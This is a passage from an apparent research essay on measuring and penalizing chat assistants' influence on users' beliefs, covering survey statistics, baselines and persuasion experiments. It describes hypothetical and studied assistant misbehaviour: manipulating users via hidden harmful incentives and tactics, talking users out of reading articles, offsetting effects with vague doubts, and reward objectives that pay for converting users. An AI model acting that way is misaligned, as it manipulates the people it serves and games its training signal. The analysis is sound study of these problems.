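A control group works less well against demand effects, which arise when participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Participants who have just spent fifteen minutes reading arguments for a policy can easily guess which way their ratings are supposed to move, while those who chatted about an unrelated subject get no such hint. The measured difference between the two groups therefore still includes this error.

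Finally, the first question may affect the second answer. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37 percent of Americans said that communist reporters should be allowed into the United States. Among those who had first considered whether Russia should admit American reporters, 73 percent said yes.

Asking the same question twice seems to distort the results less. In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared survey experiments that measured the outcome repeatedly with versions that measured it only at the end. Across six studies, the designs tended to give the same results, and the repeated measurements made the estimates much more precise. In a partial replication, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Trexler and Ollerenshaw varied the design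 of six classic experiments with 13,163 American adults and concluded that repeated measures are better for most survey experiments.

This is reassuring about estimates of the difference between groups. The first question could still change people's answers, because a change that is the same in both groups cancels out. The result is also less certain to hold for chat assistants. In an open-ended conversation, a question about overwork could prompt a user to bring up overwork, which would change the conversation. A simple check would be to skip the first question for a random part of the sample and see whether the two groups' final ratings differ by the same amount with and without it.

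### Why the size of a change misleads

A shift penalty requires a number for how much an assistant changed someone. The absolute difference between the two ratings, which counts a rise and a fall of 8 points alike, is a bad measure of this.

Suppose that the errors before and after are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{2} \approx 14.1$. If the conversation changes nothing, the expected absolute difference is

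$$\mathbb{E}\,|y_1 - y_0| = 14.1 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 11.3$$

With a true shift of $\delta$ points and $s = 14.1$, the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,|y_1 - y_0| = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\; e^{-\delta^2/2s^2} + \delta\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{s}\right) - 1\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\delta = 5$ it gives 12.0. The increase is so small because errors in the opposite direction partly hide the shift. More data don't help, since the average over a million conversations that changed nothing would still be 11.3.

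| True shift | Average change | Average absolute change | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.3 | 200 |
| 5 points up for everyone | 5 | 12.0 | 225 |
| 10 points up for everyone | 10 | 14.0 | 300 |
| 10 up for half, 10 down for the other half | 0 | 14.0 | 300 |

The average change, which keeps the sign, doesn't have this bias. Positive and negative errors cancel when researchers average over many people. If the errors don't average zero, randomization still helps. Let researchers assign people at random to policy A or policy B and subtract one group's average change from the other's:

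$$\left(\bar y_1^A - \bar y_0^A\right) - \left(\bar y_1^B - \bar y_0^B\right)$$

Comparing the two groups cancels anything that moves their ratings equally, including regression to the mean and events in the news. The result is the difference between the average shifts that the two policies cause, plus random error and any error that the policies themselves produce, such as a demand effect. The random error shrinks towards zero as the groups grow.

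In the last row of the table, a policy pushes half of its users up by 10 points and the other half down by 10, so the average change is zero and this measure misses both shifts. An assistant that told everyone they were right could have a similar effect, making both supporters and opponents of a tax more certain of their views. Researchers can look for this by measuring the average change separately among people who started out for and against the statement, and comparing each subgroup with its own control group. Without those control groups, regression to the mean would make both sides appear to moderate.

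Squaring the changes also reveals shifts that cancel. The expected squared change is the squared shift plus a constant that comes from the errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\,(y_1 - y_0)^2 = \delta^2 + 2\sigma^2$$

With $\sigma = 10$ the constant is 200. Subtracting one group's average from the other's removes it, but doesn't remove the bias in the absolute difference, because that bias depends on the shift. The subtraction works only if the errors are equally large in both groups, and a conversation that gets people to think may also make their next rating more careful. If the error after the conversation falls from 10 points to 8, the constant falls from 200 to 164, which would cancel out a true shift of 6 points.

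Squared changes are also very noisy. To detect a shift of 5 points against a control group with no shift, researchers would need about 130 people per group if they compared average changes and about 2,300 if they compared average squares. (Both figures assume the errors above, a 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift.)

### How many people a comparison takes

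Real measurements vary more than this example suggests. In Shen and colleagues' experiment on everyday advice, changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Some of that spread probably comes from conversations that affected people differently, but two ratings per person aren't enough to tell how much. Independent errors in each rating, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points, could produce all of it.

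The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\, \frac{s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured changes and $\Delta$ is the difference between the policies. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance threshold, and the 0.84 from 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that exists. With $s = 22$, detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 1,900 people per group and a difference of 1 point about 7,600. Halving the difference always quadruples the number of people.

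Without the first rating, the experiment would need even more people. If ratings after the conversation vary between people with a standard deviation of, say, 30 points, detecting a 1-point difference from those ratings alone takes about 14,100 people per group, compared with the 7,600 above when comparing changes. A regression that estimates the policy's effect on the final rating and adjusts for the first rating would take about 6,600. Hackenburg and colleagues use this kind of regression to analyse their attitude experiments.

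Experiments of this size are possible, since one study of political persuasion had 76,977 participants. A developer could compare two versions of an assistant on a few statements before release, but running such a trial for every small update during training would be much harder.

It isn't possible to score a single conversation this way. With the smaller errors from the earlier example, if a conversation truly raised a belief by 5 points, there is still a 36 percent chance that the rating falls. A measured change would have to exceed about 28 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Asking more questions helps a little, but averaging repeated measurements can't help, because nobody can have the same conversation again in the same state of mind.

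Pre–post ratings can show that one policy shifts beliefs more than another, but developers can learn very little from them about which conversations caused the difference. A penalty on the absolute change would be 11.3 points for a conversation that changed nothing and 12.0 for one that shifted a belief by 5. To score individual conversations usefully, developers would need a model that has learned the expected effect from many similar conversations.

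### Whether the change lasts

If a conversation only brings some reasons to mind, its effect should fade. Costello and colleagues tested this by recontacting participants in their first experiment after ten days and two months. The conversations reduced belief in the chosen conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still present at two months. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell, which is harder to explain if people merely conceded an argument about one theory.

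The journal *Science*, which had published the work, later issued a notice of concern. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The corrected data they released in September 2026 contain 748 participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

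The effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments faded much more. Participants had a text conversation with either an AI model or a human persuader about one of ten British policy proposals. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject. Compared with this group, agreement rose by 4.7 points when the persuader was an ordinary online worker, 8.3 points when it was an elite competitive debater, and about 14 points when it was an AI model. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the volume of information it provided. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

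In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments rated the same proposals again, in most cases about ten months after their conversations. Among those who returned, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The difference from the conspiracy experiments may come from the longer wait, or from the subject, since people often hear arguments about government policy.

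Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by inattention or by demand effects, where participants say what they think the researchers want. That seems right for the 1.9 points that remained, but the other 11 could have been real persuasion that wore off, a temporary change in which reasons came to mind, or a demand effect.

For a shift penalty, this means ratings taken right after a conversation mostly measure effects that will be gone within a year. Short-lived effects can still matter if the person votes or signs something in the meantime, and repeated conversations might renew them, though these experiments didn't test that. Measuring only the lasting part would require far more people and a long wait. If two policies differ by 2 points immediately and 14 percent of the effect remains, as it did for the AI, the lasting difference is 0.28 points.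 With the same spread of 22 points, detecting it would take about 97,000 people per group and ten months.

### Measuring what people do

Another way around noisy ratings is to observe behaviour that costs people money. In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues paid 2,888 people a £1 bonus. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional fundraiser, or a model that discussed a neutral subject. They could then give any part of the bonus to Save the Children. The 18 fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

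People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked with a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI increased both the share of people who gave anything and the amount donors gave. The researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later and detected no effect of either kind of conversation.

Donating costs participants money, so a donation is harder to dismiss than a rating on a scale. But the stakes were low, and participants knew that the researchers would see what they gave, so demand effects are possible. There was also no earlier donation to compare against. The researchers adjusted for participants' earlier opinions of the charity and stated willingness to donate, and otherwise relied on random assignment.

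We can't tell from a donation, or from the choice of a sponsored book, whether a belief or a preference changed. Belief ratings also can't replace measures of behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated. In that work, conversations full of information, the kind that moved attitudes most, were less effective at getting people to act politically. A policy with a small measured effect on beliefs could therefore have a large effect on what people do.

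## What should a user's changed belief be compared with?

People change their minds without any help from an assistant. They think a question over, follow the news or talk to a friend. A difference between two ratings is therefore not yet an induced shift. To get one, researchers have to subtract the belief that the person would have held otherwise:

$$\text{shift} = b_1^{\text{chat}} - b_1^{\text{baseline}}$$

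Nobody can observe both what a person believes after talking to an assistant and what that same person would otherwise have believed, though researchers can estimate the average of each from randomly assigned groups. The harder problem is that "otherwise" can mean several things.

### One chat, several shifts

Suppose a group's average agreement with a disputed statement falls from 70 to 40 out of 100 after a chat. Similar people who didn't have the chat end up at 68, perhaps because of something in the news. Others, who read a text with the arguments on both sides, end up at 45. The shift is 30 points compared with the initial belief, 28 compared with no chat, and 5 compared with the balanced text.

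Only the 28 fits the definition of an induced shift. The 5 measures how much further the chat moved people than a fair summary would have. A developer might reasonably care more about the 5, since reading the arguments is a normal way to change one's mind. So the best baseline for measuring influence may be a bad choice when deciding how much influence to penalize.

For each baseline, the table shows a penalty equal to the distance between that baseline and the group's final agreement. In the last column, the right level of agreement is 0 because the statement is assumed to be false.

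| Average agreement after the chat | Initial belief (70) | No chat (68) | Balanced text (45) | Truth (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 2 | 25 | 70 |
| 68 | 2 | 0 | 23 | 68 |
| 45 | 25 | 23 | 0 | 45 |
| 40 | 30 | 28 | 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 60 | 58 | 35 | 10 |

Training pushes an assistant towards the lowest number in whichever column the developer picks. If the baseline is the initial belief or no chat, the assistant learns to leave a false belief alone. If the baseline is the balanced text, it learns to stop when agreement falls to 45, which corrects little more than a third of the error. Lowering agreement to 10 would bring a penalty of 35 points, compared with 25 for leaving the error untouched. But if the statement is true, the fall from 70 to 40 is a harm, and the balanced text caused a fall nearly as large.

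### The initial belief and no conversation

Researchers who study side effects faced the same choice earlier, when they looked for ways to penalize a robot or game-playing agent for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared several baselines in small grid worlds. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, which the paper calls interference, because an eaten dish would have counted as a change.

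A chat assistant penalized for moving users away from their initial beliefs would have a similar incentive. If a user mentions an article that might change their mind, the assistant can lower its penalty by talking them out of reading it. The measured initial belief also depends on how researchers ask about it. Costello and colleagues note that explaining a belief can expose gaps in one's understanding, so people may give a different first rating if they explain the belief before rating it.

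Using no conversation as the baseline removes the incentive to interfere, since the article would have changed the user's mind anyway, but it gives the assistant an incentive to undo its own effects. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to destruction. With inaction as the baseline, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. An assistant could likewise explain the evidence on a vaccine well enough to earn a good rating, then end with vague doubts that return the user to their old belief. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that such offsetting can itself be harmful. A user who changed jobs after a long talk with an assistant may not benefit if the assistant now argues for the old job.

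Krakovna and colleagues avoid offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. For a chat, this means comparing the user's belief after each reply with what it would have been if the assistant had stayed silent at that point. The penalty counts each effect once, and the assistant can't reduce it by undoing the effect later. To count delayed effects, the designer has to simulate the rest of the conversation both after the reply and after silence.

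However, an assistant should sometimes undo its own effects. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it before the wind knocks over a vase. An assistant that overstated a claim should likewise correct itself. With the stepwise baseline, the assistant is penalized for the overstatement when it makes it, and correcting it doesn't reduce that penalty. If the penalty counts movement in either direction, the correction even increases the total.

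Doing nothing isn't always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a highway, which will probably crash if its driving system stops acting. Similarly, an assistant's silence would be a poor baseline when a user has just described chest pains. Without the assistant, most people would search the web or ask a different assistant, so the no-conversation baseline depends on what else is available and will change over time.

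### Neutral assistants and balanced texts

The recommender method used random slates to approximate how preferences would develop without the policy's selection. Random slates have no clear counterpart in dialogue. A random slate still contains real films that the user can choose from, but a string of random words wouldn't work as a reply. A random reply drawn from a language model would make sense, but it would reflect whatever slant the model learned in training. A developer could instead have the assistant argue for a randomly chosen side. Its influence might then cancel out across users, but each user would still have heard the case for only one side.

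A neutral assistant, which discusses the subject without taking a side, seems closer in purpose to the random recommender. This comparison would separate the effect of an assistant's slant from the effect of thinking a question through with somebody, but an assistant can influence people without recommending anything.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas and fill in a questionnaire about their own values after each one. For the second of three dilemmas, most participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The rest read fixed considerations that the same three models had generated. The chatbots' instructions named no values and told them not to recommend a decision. Compared with the readers, people who had chatted still gave more weight to personal values, mainly self-enhancement,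 and less to social ones. The differences were 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and shrank to near zero by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot.

The experiment was small, with around 50 people per group if the groups were equal in size, and it used a questionnaire to measure people's values, not their decisions. But all three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction. If a developer used one of them as the neutral baseline for another, their shared influence would cancel out and go unpenalized.

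Anyone can read a balanced text and object to it, but its wording still determines what counts as influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) shows this with one-sided texts. In the study, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to argue for one option, or read flip cards that also favoured one option. On a choice between fictional health supplements, people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option were less likely to strengthen that belief after one version of the chat than after reading the cards.

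The cards may have been more persuasive than the chat, so this result doesn't mean that the chat weakened anyone's belief. Every participant got one-sided information of some kind, so the experiment can't show how far the chat moved people compared with no information. A penalty that used these cards as its baseline would treat their slant as zero influence. A balanced text would be better, but somebody would have to write one for every tracked statement and decide how much space each side deserves. Giving a false claim as much space as its refutation would mislead readers.

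### What people conclude after deliberating

Another possible standard is what people come to think after discussing an issue with others and hearing from experts. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to measure this at Stanford in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them vetted briefing materials, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. The organizers then survey the same people again.

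Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, compared the effects of chatbots with those of four such polls in the United States:

| Deliberative poll | Year | US participants |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (taxes and benefits) | 2019 | 523 |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy | 2021 | 962 |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform | 2022 | 582 |
| Meta Community Forum (AI chatbots) | 2023 | 393 |

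The researchers took 65 policy proposals on 12 topics from these polls and recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic before and after talking with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The researchers assigned three quarters of the participants to discuss the topic, while a control group talked about travel. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

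Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the chats too. The association was statistically significant for the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01), and the control group showed no sign of it. The six models had similar effects, even though participants rated some of them as much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

The chats did differ from the polls in their effect on disagreement. Deliberation in the polls had reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chats, the gap was about the same as before (+0.03, p = 0.71). The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly in the chats, though not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may tell users what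 they want to hear more often than political opponents do.

An association between average changes is also a loose standard, because a model that doubled every shift found in the polls would correlate with them perfectly. Suppose deliberation would have moved the group in the worked case from 70 to 55. The chat moved it to 40, in the same direction but twice as far. A poll also gives only a group average, so a developer can't use it to work out where a particular user would have ended up.

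Hewitt and colleagues raise several objections to their own benchmark. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is free of bias. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Results also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration. Finally, a chatbot might inform someone better than a deliberative poll would, and it would then be wrong to penalize the chatbot for the difference. They advise against using the benchmark as a training target.

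### The truth, and how the belief changed

For factual statements, the developer can compare the user's belief with the facts, as Abdulhai and colleagues did in training. This is the only baseline in the table that rewards an assistant for fully correcting a false belief. Where the facts are uncertain, the developer would have to compare the user's confidence with the level that the evidence supports, and people who dispute the statement will often dispute that level too.

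A user's arriving at the truth also doesn't show that the assistant persuaded them fairly. One chat might lower a user's agreement with a claim from 70 to 40 by presenting a good study, and another by repeating a counterclaim until the user gives in. In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) try to separate the two. They call a change that follows new evidence "revision" and one that comes from the model's nudging "drift". Their benchmark has 2,400 dialogue histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, on health, politics, personal values and products. Some sessions introduce new evidence, while others only pressure the user. Annotators scored the user's beliefs after every session.

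The users are invented characters. Annotators wrote 960 of the histories, and a language model generated the other 1,440, so the belief scores describe what readers inferred about these characters. The seven models in the study, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read finished sessions and predicted the scores. Myakala and colleagues conclude from the results that current models are already reinforcing users' beliefs, but the models couldn't have influenced anyone in dialogues that someone else wrote.

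Their Evidence Sensitivity Index is still a useful idea. It is the share of evidence sessions in which the model's predicted belief changes noticeably, minus the same share for pressure sessions. When the models could look up earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.63 and GPT-4o +0.42. The measure of drift is less convincing. It multiplies the predicted change by the change that annotators recorded, so if they recorded none, the model gets a perfect score whatever it predicted. If they did record a change, a model that predicts it correctly gets a worse score.

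If a penalty exempted belief changes that follow new evidence, an assistant could mislead users without being penalized, because in most chats it supplies the evidence and can present only the true facts that favour one side. Checking for manipulative wording wouldn't solve this. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments on public policy, the model used a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear, in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to use such cues and in 8.8 percent when given only a covert goal. The two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs.

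### When the preferences themselves change

There is no fact of the matter about whether free time is worth more than money, so preferences need some other standard. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI system should optimize if it can change what the user wants. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which a system takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, moves to a new state and receives a reward. They then add a second state, $\theta$, for everything in the user's mind that affects how the user judges outcomes. An action can change both:

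$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each $\theta$ comes with its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can be good by the user's old preferences and bad by the new ones. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always does nothing. A policy $\pi$ influences the user if

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

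where $H$ is the number of steps. This is the no-conversation baseline, applied to the whole course of a user's preferences. It identifies influence without calling it good or bad.

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values every further exposure at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him. The system should never have started if it is judged by his original preferences, but it should never stop if it is judged by his new ones. The same numbers could describe someone who hates their first piano lessons and then comes to love playing. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that changing the story can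 make the influence look desirable, so the formalism alone isn't enough to determine which preferences should count.

They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences judge each step:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at that moment, $\theta_t$ | Changing people pays if they become easier to please |
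| Final reward | The user's at the end, $\theta_H$ | Earlier objections don't count, so manipulation pays even more |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start, $\theta_0$ | Locks in old preferences and can still change people |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had under inaction | Can't count improvements beyond that, and can still change people |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\theta_t$, but only policies that cause no influence qualify | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
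| Myopic reward | $\theta_t$, looking one step ahead | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | A "correct" set, $\theta^*$, that the designer picks | Someone has to pick it, and it can still change people |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the user could come to have | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

Real-time reward and final reward fail for much the same reason. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which the user has two possible states and can't return to the first after leaving it. They prove that if the changed user yields a higher average reward, real-time reward favours influence over a long enough period. Final reward favours influence even without a long period. They compare final reward to fine-tuning from human feedback, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when any flattery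 has already affected them.

Judging by fixed preferences could lead a system to change people, though the reason is less obvious. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it. If he became a poet, he would hate it. An assistant that scores his life by his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he gets. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. Privileged reward does too, if the designer decides that the ambition is what counts.

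The constrained objective rules this out by forbidding all influence, which amounts to a shift penalty of unlimited weight with no conversation as the baseline. It also forbids tutoring that changes what a student cares about. ParetoUD is more permissive. It allows influence, but only if every possible version of the user would find the policy at least as good as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

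Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be made better for one version of the user without becoming worse for another. The condition covers every user state that any policy could bring about, including states that only manipulation could produce. So if some policy could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that version of him can block a policy that the actual Bob would welcome.

These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every reward function and how an action changes the user, but no developer of a chat assistant knows either. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without solving the problem.

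### Replies and later work

One response is to treat a change in preferences as learning. On this view, people gradually discover their stable underlying preferences, so an assistant should serve the preferences they would have if they were well informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that this covers only some changes. A worker who learns that overtime rarely leads to promotion is better informed, but someone who simply comes to care more about family is not, and their new preferences are no more rational than the old ones.

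*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines how people's judgements about allocating kidneys vary over time, and argues that the right response depends on why a judgement changed. If someone has legitimately changed their mind, a system could give more weight to their recent answers. If their answers only vary at random, it should use a method that tolerates noise. A developer can't tell which of these happened from two ratings of the same statement.

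Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would judge the whole path a person's preferences take instead of the distance from one baseline. They want the path to be coherent, grounded in good information, subject to limits on manipulation, and endorsed by the person on reflection. They also distinguish urges, goals, identity and values, which may move in different directions during the same conversation.

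To use these criteria in a penalty, a developer would have to measure them, and endorsement, for example, is hard to measure. If the developer asks users afterwards whether they are glad to have changed, Bob the conspiracy theorist will say yes. Asking beforehand lets users reject any change that their current preferences oppose, and people can't say in advance whether they would welcome an argument they haven't heard.

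## How well can belief change be predicted from a conversation?

Researchers can ask experiment participants what they believe, but a developer can't keep asking every user. A shift penalty therefore needs a shift estimator that works from the conversation. Most published estimators use a finished conversation to estimate whether, or how far, the user's belief moved. For training, a developer has the harder task of predicting how far a new version of the assistant will move people's beliefs before anyone has talked to it.

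### Predicting from the transcript

Shen and colleagues ran the most direct test of prediction from transcripts, using their experiment on everyday advice. They randomly assigned 1,035 participants to six conditions. In four, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive, either harmful (such as making the user dependent on AI) or prosocial, and it either tailored its replies to a profile of the participant or kept them generic. Before each reply, it also received three randomly drawn manipulation tactics, such as guilt or an appeal to popularity, and could use one or none. In the other two conditions, GPT-4o gave balanced pros and cons, with or without the profile. Conversations lasted 5 to 10 turns.

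Ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points on the 0–100 scale. The signed changes had a median near zero and a standard deviation of 22.4 points. Giving the assistant a harmful incentive about doubled the odds that a person moved towards the harmful belief. But everyone in the experiment had a conversation, so the changes also include any differences between the two ratings that would have occurred without one.

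Shen and colleagues then gave four language models the transcript, the statement and the participant's initial rating. Each model wrote a few sentences of reasoning and predicted the final rating. The last row of the table, which is not from their paper, shows how well someone would do without reading anything, by guessing the average change (22.4) or no change (15.7) for everyone.

| Predictor | Correlation with actual change | Root-mean-square error | Mean absolute error | Average error (predicted minus actual) |
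|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.460 | 19.98 | 14.33 | −1.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.436 | 21.92 | 16.55 | +2.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.409 | 21.26 | 15.87 | +2.14 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.384 | 21.29 | 15.64 | −0.13 |
| Same guess for everyone | none | 22.4 | 15.7 | |

Root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 11 percent lower for GPT-4o than for the constant guess, but only 2 percent lower for Llama. On mean absolute error, Gemini and Llama did worse than a guess of no change, and DeepSeek did about as well.

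The correlations look better than the errors because a correlation ignores scale. A model that predicts a change of 30 points whenever the real change is 10 has a perfect correlation and large errors. If a developer rescaled each model's predictions in the best linear way, using past data, the remaining error would be

$$s\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the changes and $r$ the correlation. For Llama this gives 20.2 points, down from 21.9, so it probably predicted changes that were too large. After rescaling, all four models would have errors between 19.9 and 20.7 points. No estimator could get close to zero, because the ratings themselves are noisy. If half of the variance in the changes were rating error, even a perfect estimator would be off by about 15.8 points and reach a correlation of only 0.71.

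Evaluations should routinely compare a predictor with a constant guess, as *Change My View?* (2026) does. Llama 3 gets an online post and the reply as it unfolds, and rates from 1 to 10 how likely the poster is to change their opinion. The evaluation converts the ratings to probabilities and measures how much they improve on always predicting the overall rate of opinion change.

### How much comes from the conversation

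Shen and colleagues take their correlations as evidence that the content of a conversation carries real information about belief change. That is probably true, but the models also knew the initial rating, which predicts part of the change through regression to the mean. In the earlier example, where true beliefs had a standard deviation of 20 points and rating errors one of 10, the correlation between the first rating $y_0$ and the change is

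$$\frac{-10^2}{\sqrt{2 \times 10^2}\,\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2}} \approx -0.32$$

even if nobody's belief changes at all. A predictor that moved every rating some way towards the average would therefore reach a correlation of 0.32 without reading a word. The real ratings may be more or less reliable than this, so the figure isn't an estimate for the experiment. But Shen and colleagues don't compare the models with a predictor that uses only the initial rating, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.38 to 0.46 comes from the transcripts. Since they have published the data, anyone could check.

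The average errors in the table matter for comparing assistants, even though they look small. Shen and colleagues report an effect size that implies an average change of only about 3 points, so Llama's average error of 2.8 points is almost as large as the change it was predicting.

Profiles of the participants, which covered demographics, personality scores, moral values and life goals, helped little. They raised the correlation noticeably for DeepSeek (to 0.424) but barely changed it for the other three models. All four models predicted lower final ratings with a profile. This reduced the average error of Llama and Gemini, whose predictions had been too high, and increased that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

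Accuracy also seemed to depend on what the assistant was doing. GPT-4o's predictions correlated best with the actual changes (0.54) when the assistant had a harmful incentive and used the profile. When it used the profile with a prosocial incentive, the correlations for the four models were only 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt persuasion is easier to predict. But for three of the models, the size of the errors didn't differ significantly between conditions, so the pattern is tentative. If the pattern holds, the estimates behind a penalty would be least reliable when an assistant influences someone for their own good.

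The researchers acknowledge that they measured beliefs only right after the conversation, that people could interpret the statements differently, and that they avoided high-stakes topics. GPT-4o was the only assistant in the main study. A repeat with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced belief changes of nearly the same average size, but Shen and colleagues don't report how well the predictors did on those conversations. All four predictors are now old models and had no training on the task, so more accurate prediction is probably possible.

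### Why manipulation detectors don't solve this

Penalizing manipulative wording may be a poor substitute for predicting belief change. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score all 1,035 conversations using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion, then compared the scores with the absolute change in each person's rating. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, none of them significant. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.137.

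Comparing that 0.137 with GPT-4o's 0.46 would be unfair because the detectors didn't get the initial rating. Rating errors also make up much of the absolute change, so even a detector that perfectly identified the influential conversations would produce scores that correlate only modestly with that change. A better test would compare average scores with average shifts across many versions of an assistant.

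Still, the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues support the same conclusion, since more manipulative cues didn't change significantly more minds. Shen and colleagues add that detecting manipulation is worthwhile for its own sake, which seems right because people can object to being manipulated even when it doesn't work. But a detector's score can't be used as a measure of how much beliefs shifted.

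### Following belief turn by turn

An estimator can learn little from two ratings per conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) collected more in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* by asking people to rate the statement again after every message from GPT-5, which argued against their initial position. The researchers then divided 84 people into two groups by how their ratings changed during the conversation. One group of 44 people ended up about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position, and the other 40 people ended up about 44 points closer. The second group moved a long way early on and then drifted partly back.

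The average change across both groups is about 23 points, so predicting that for everyone would miss the typical member of either group by about 20 points. A good estimator would first have to predict whose beliefs will change at all. However, the sample is small, and the clustering method would divide even a smooth spread of changes into groups. Answering the same question after each message may also have changed how people responded to the next message.

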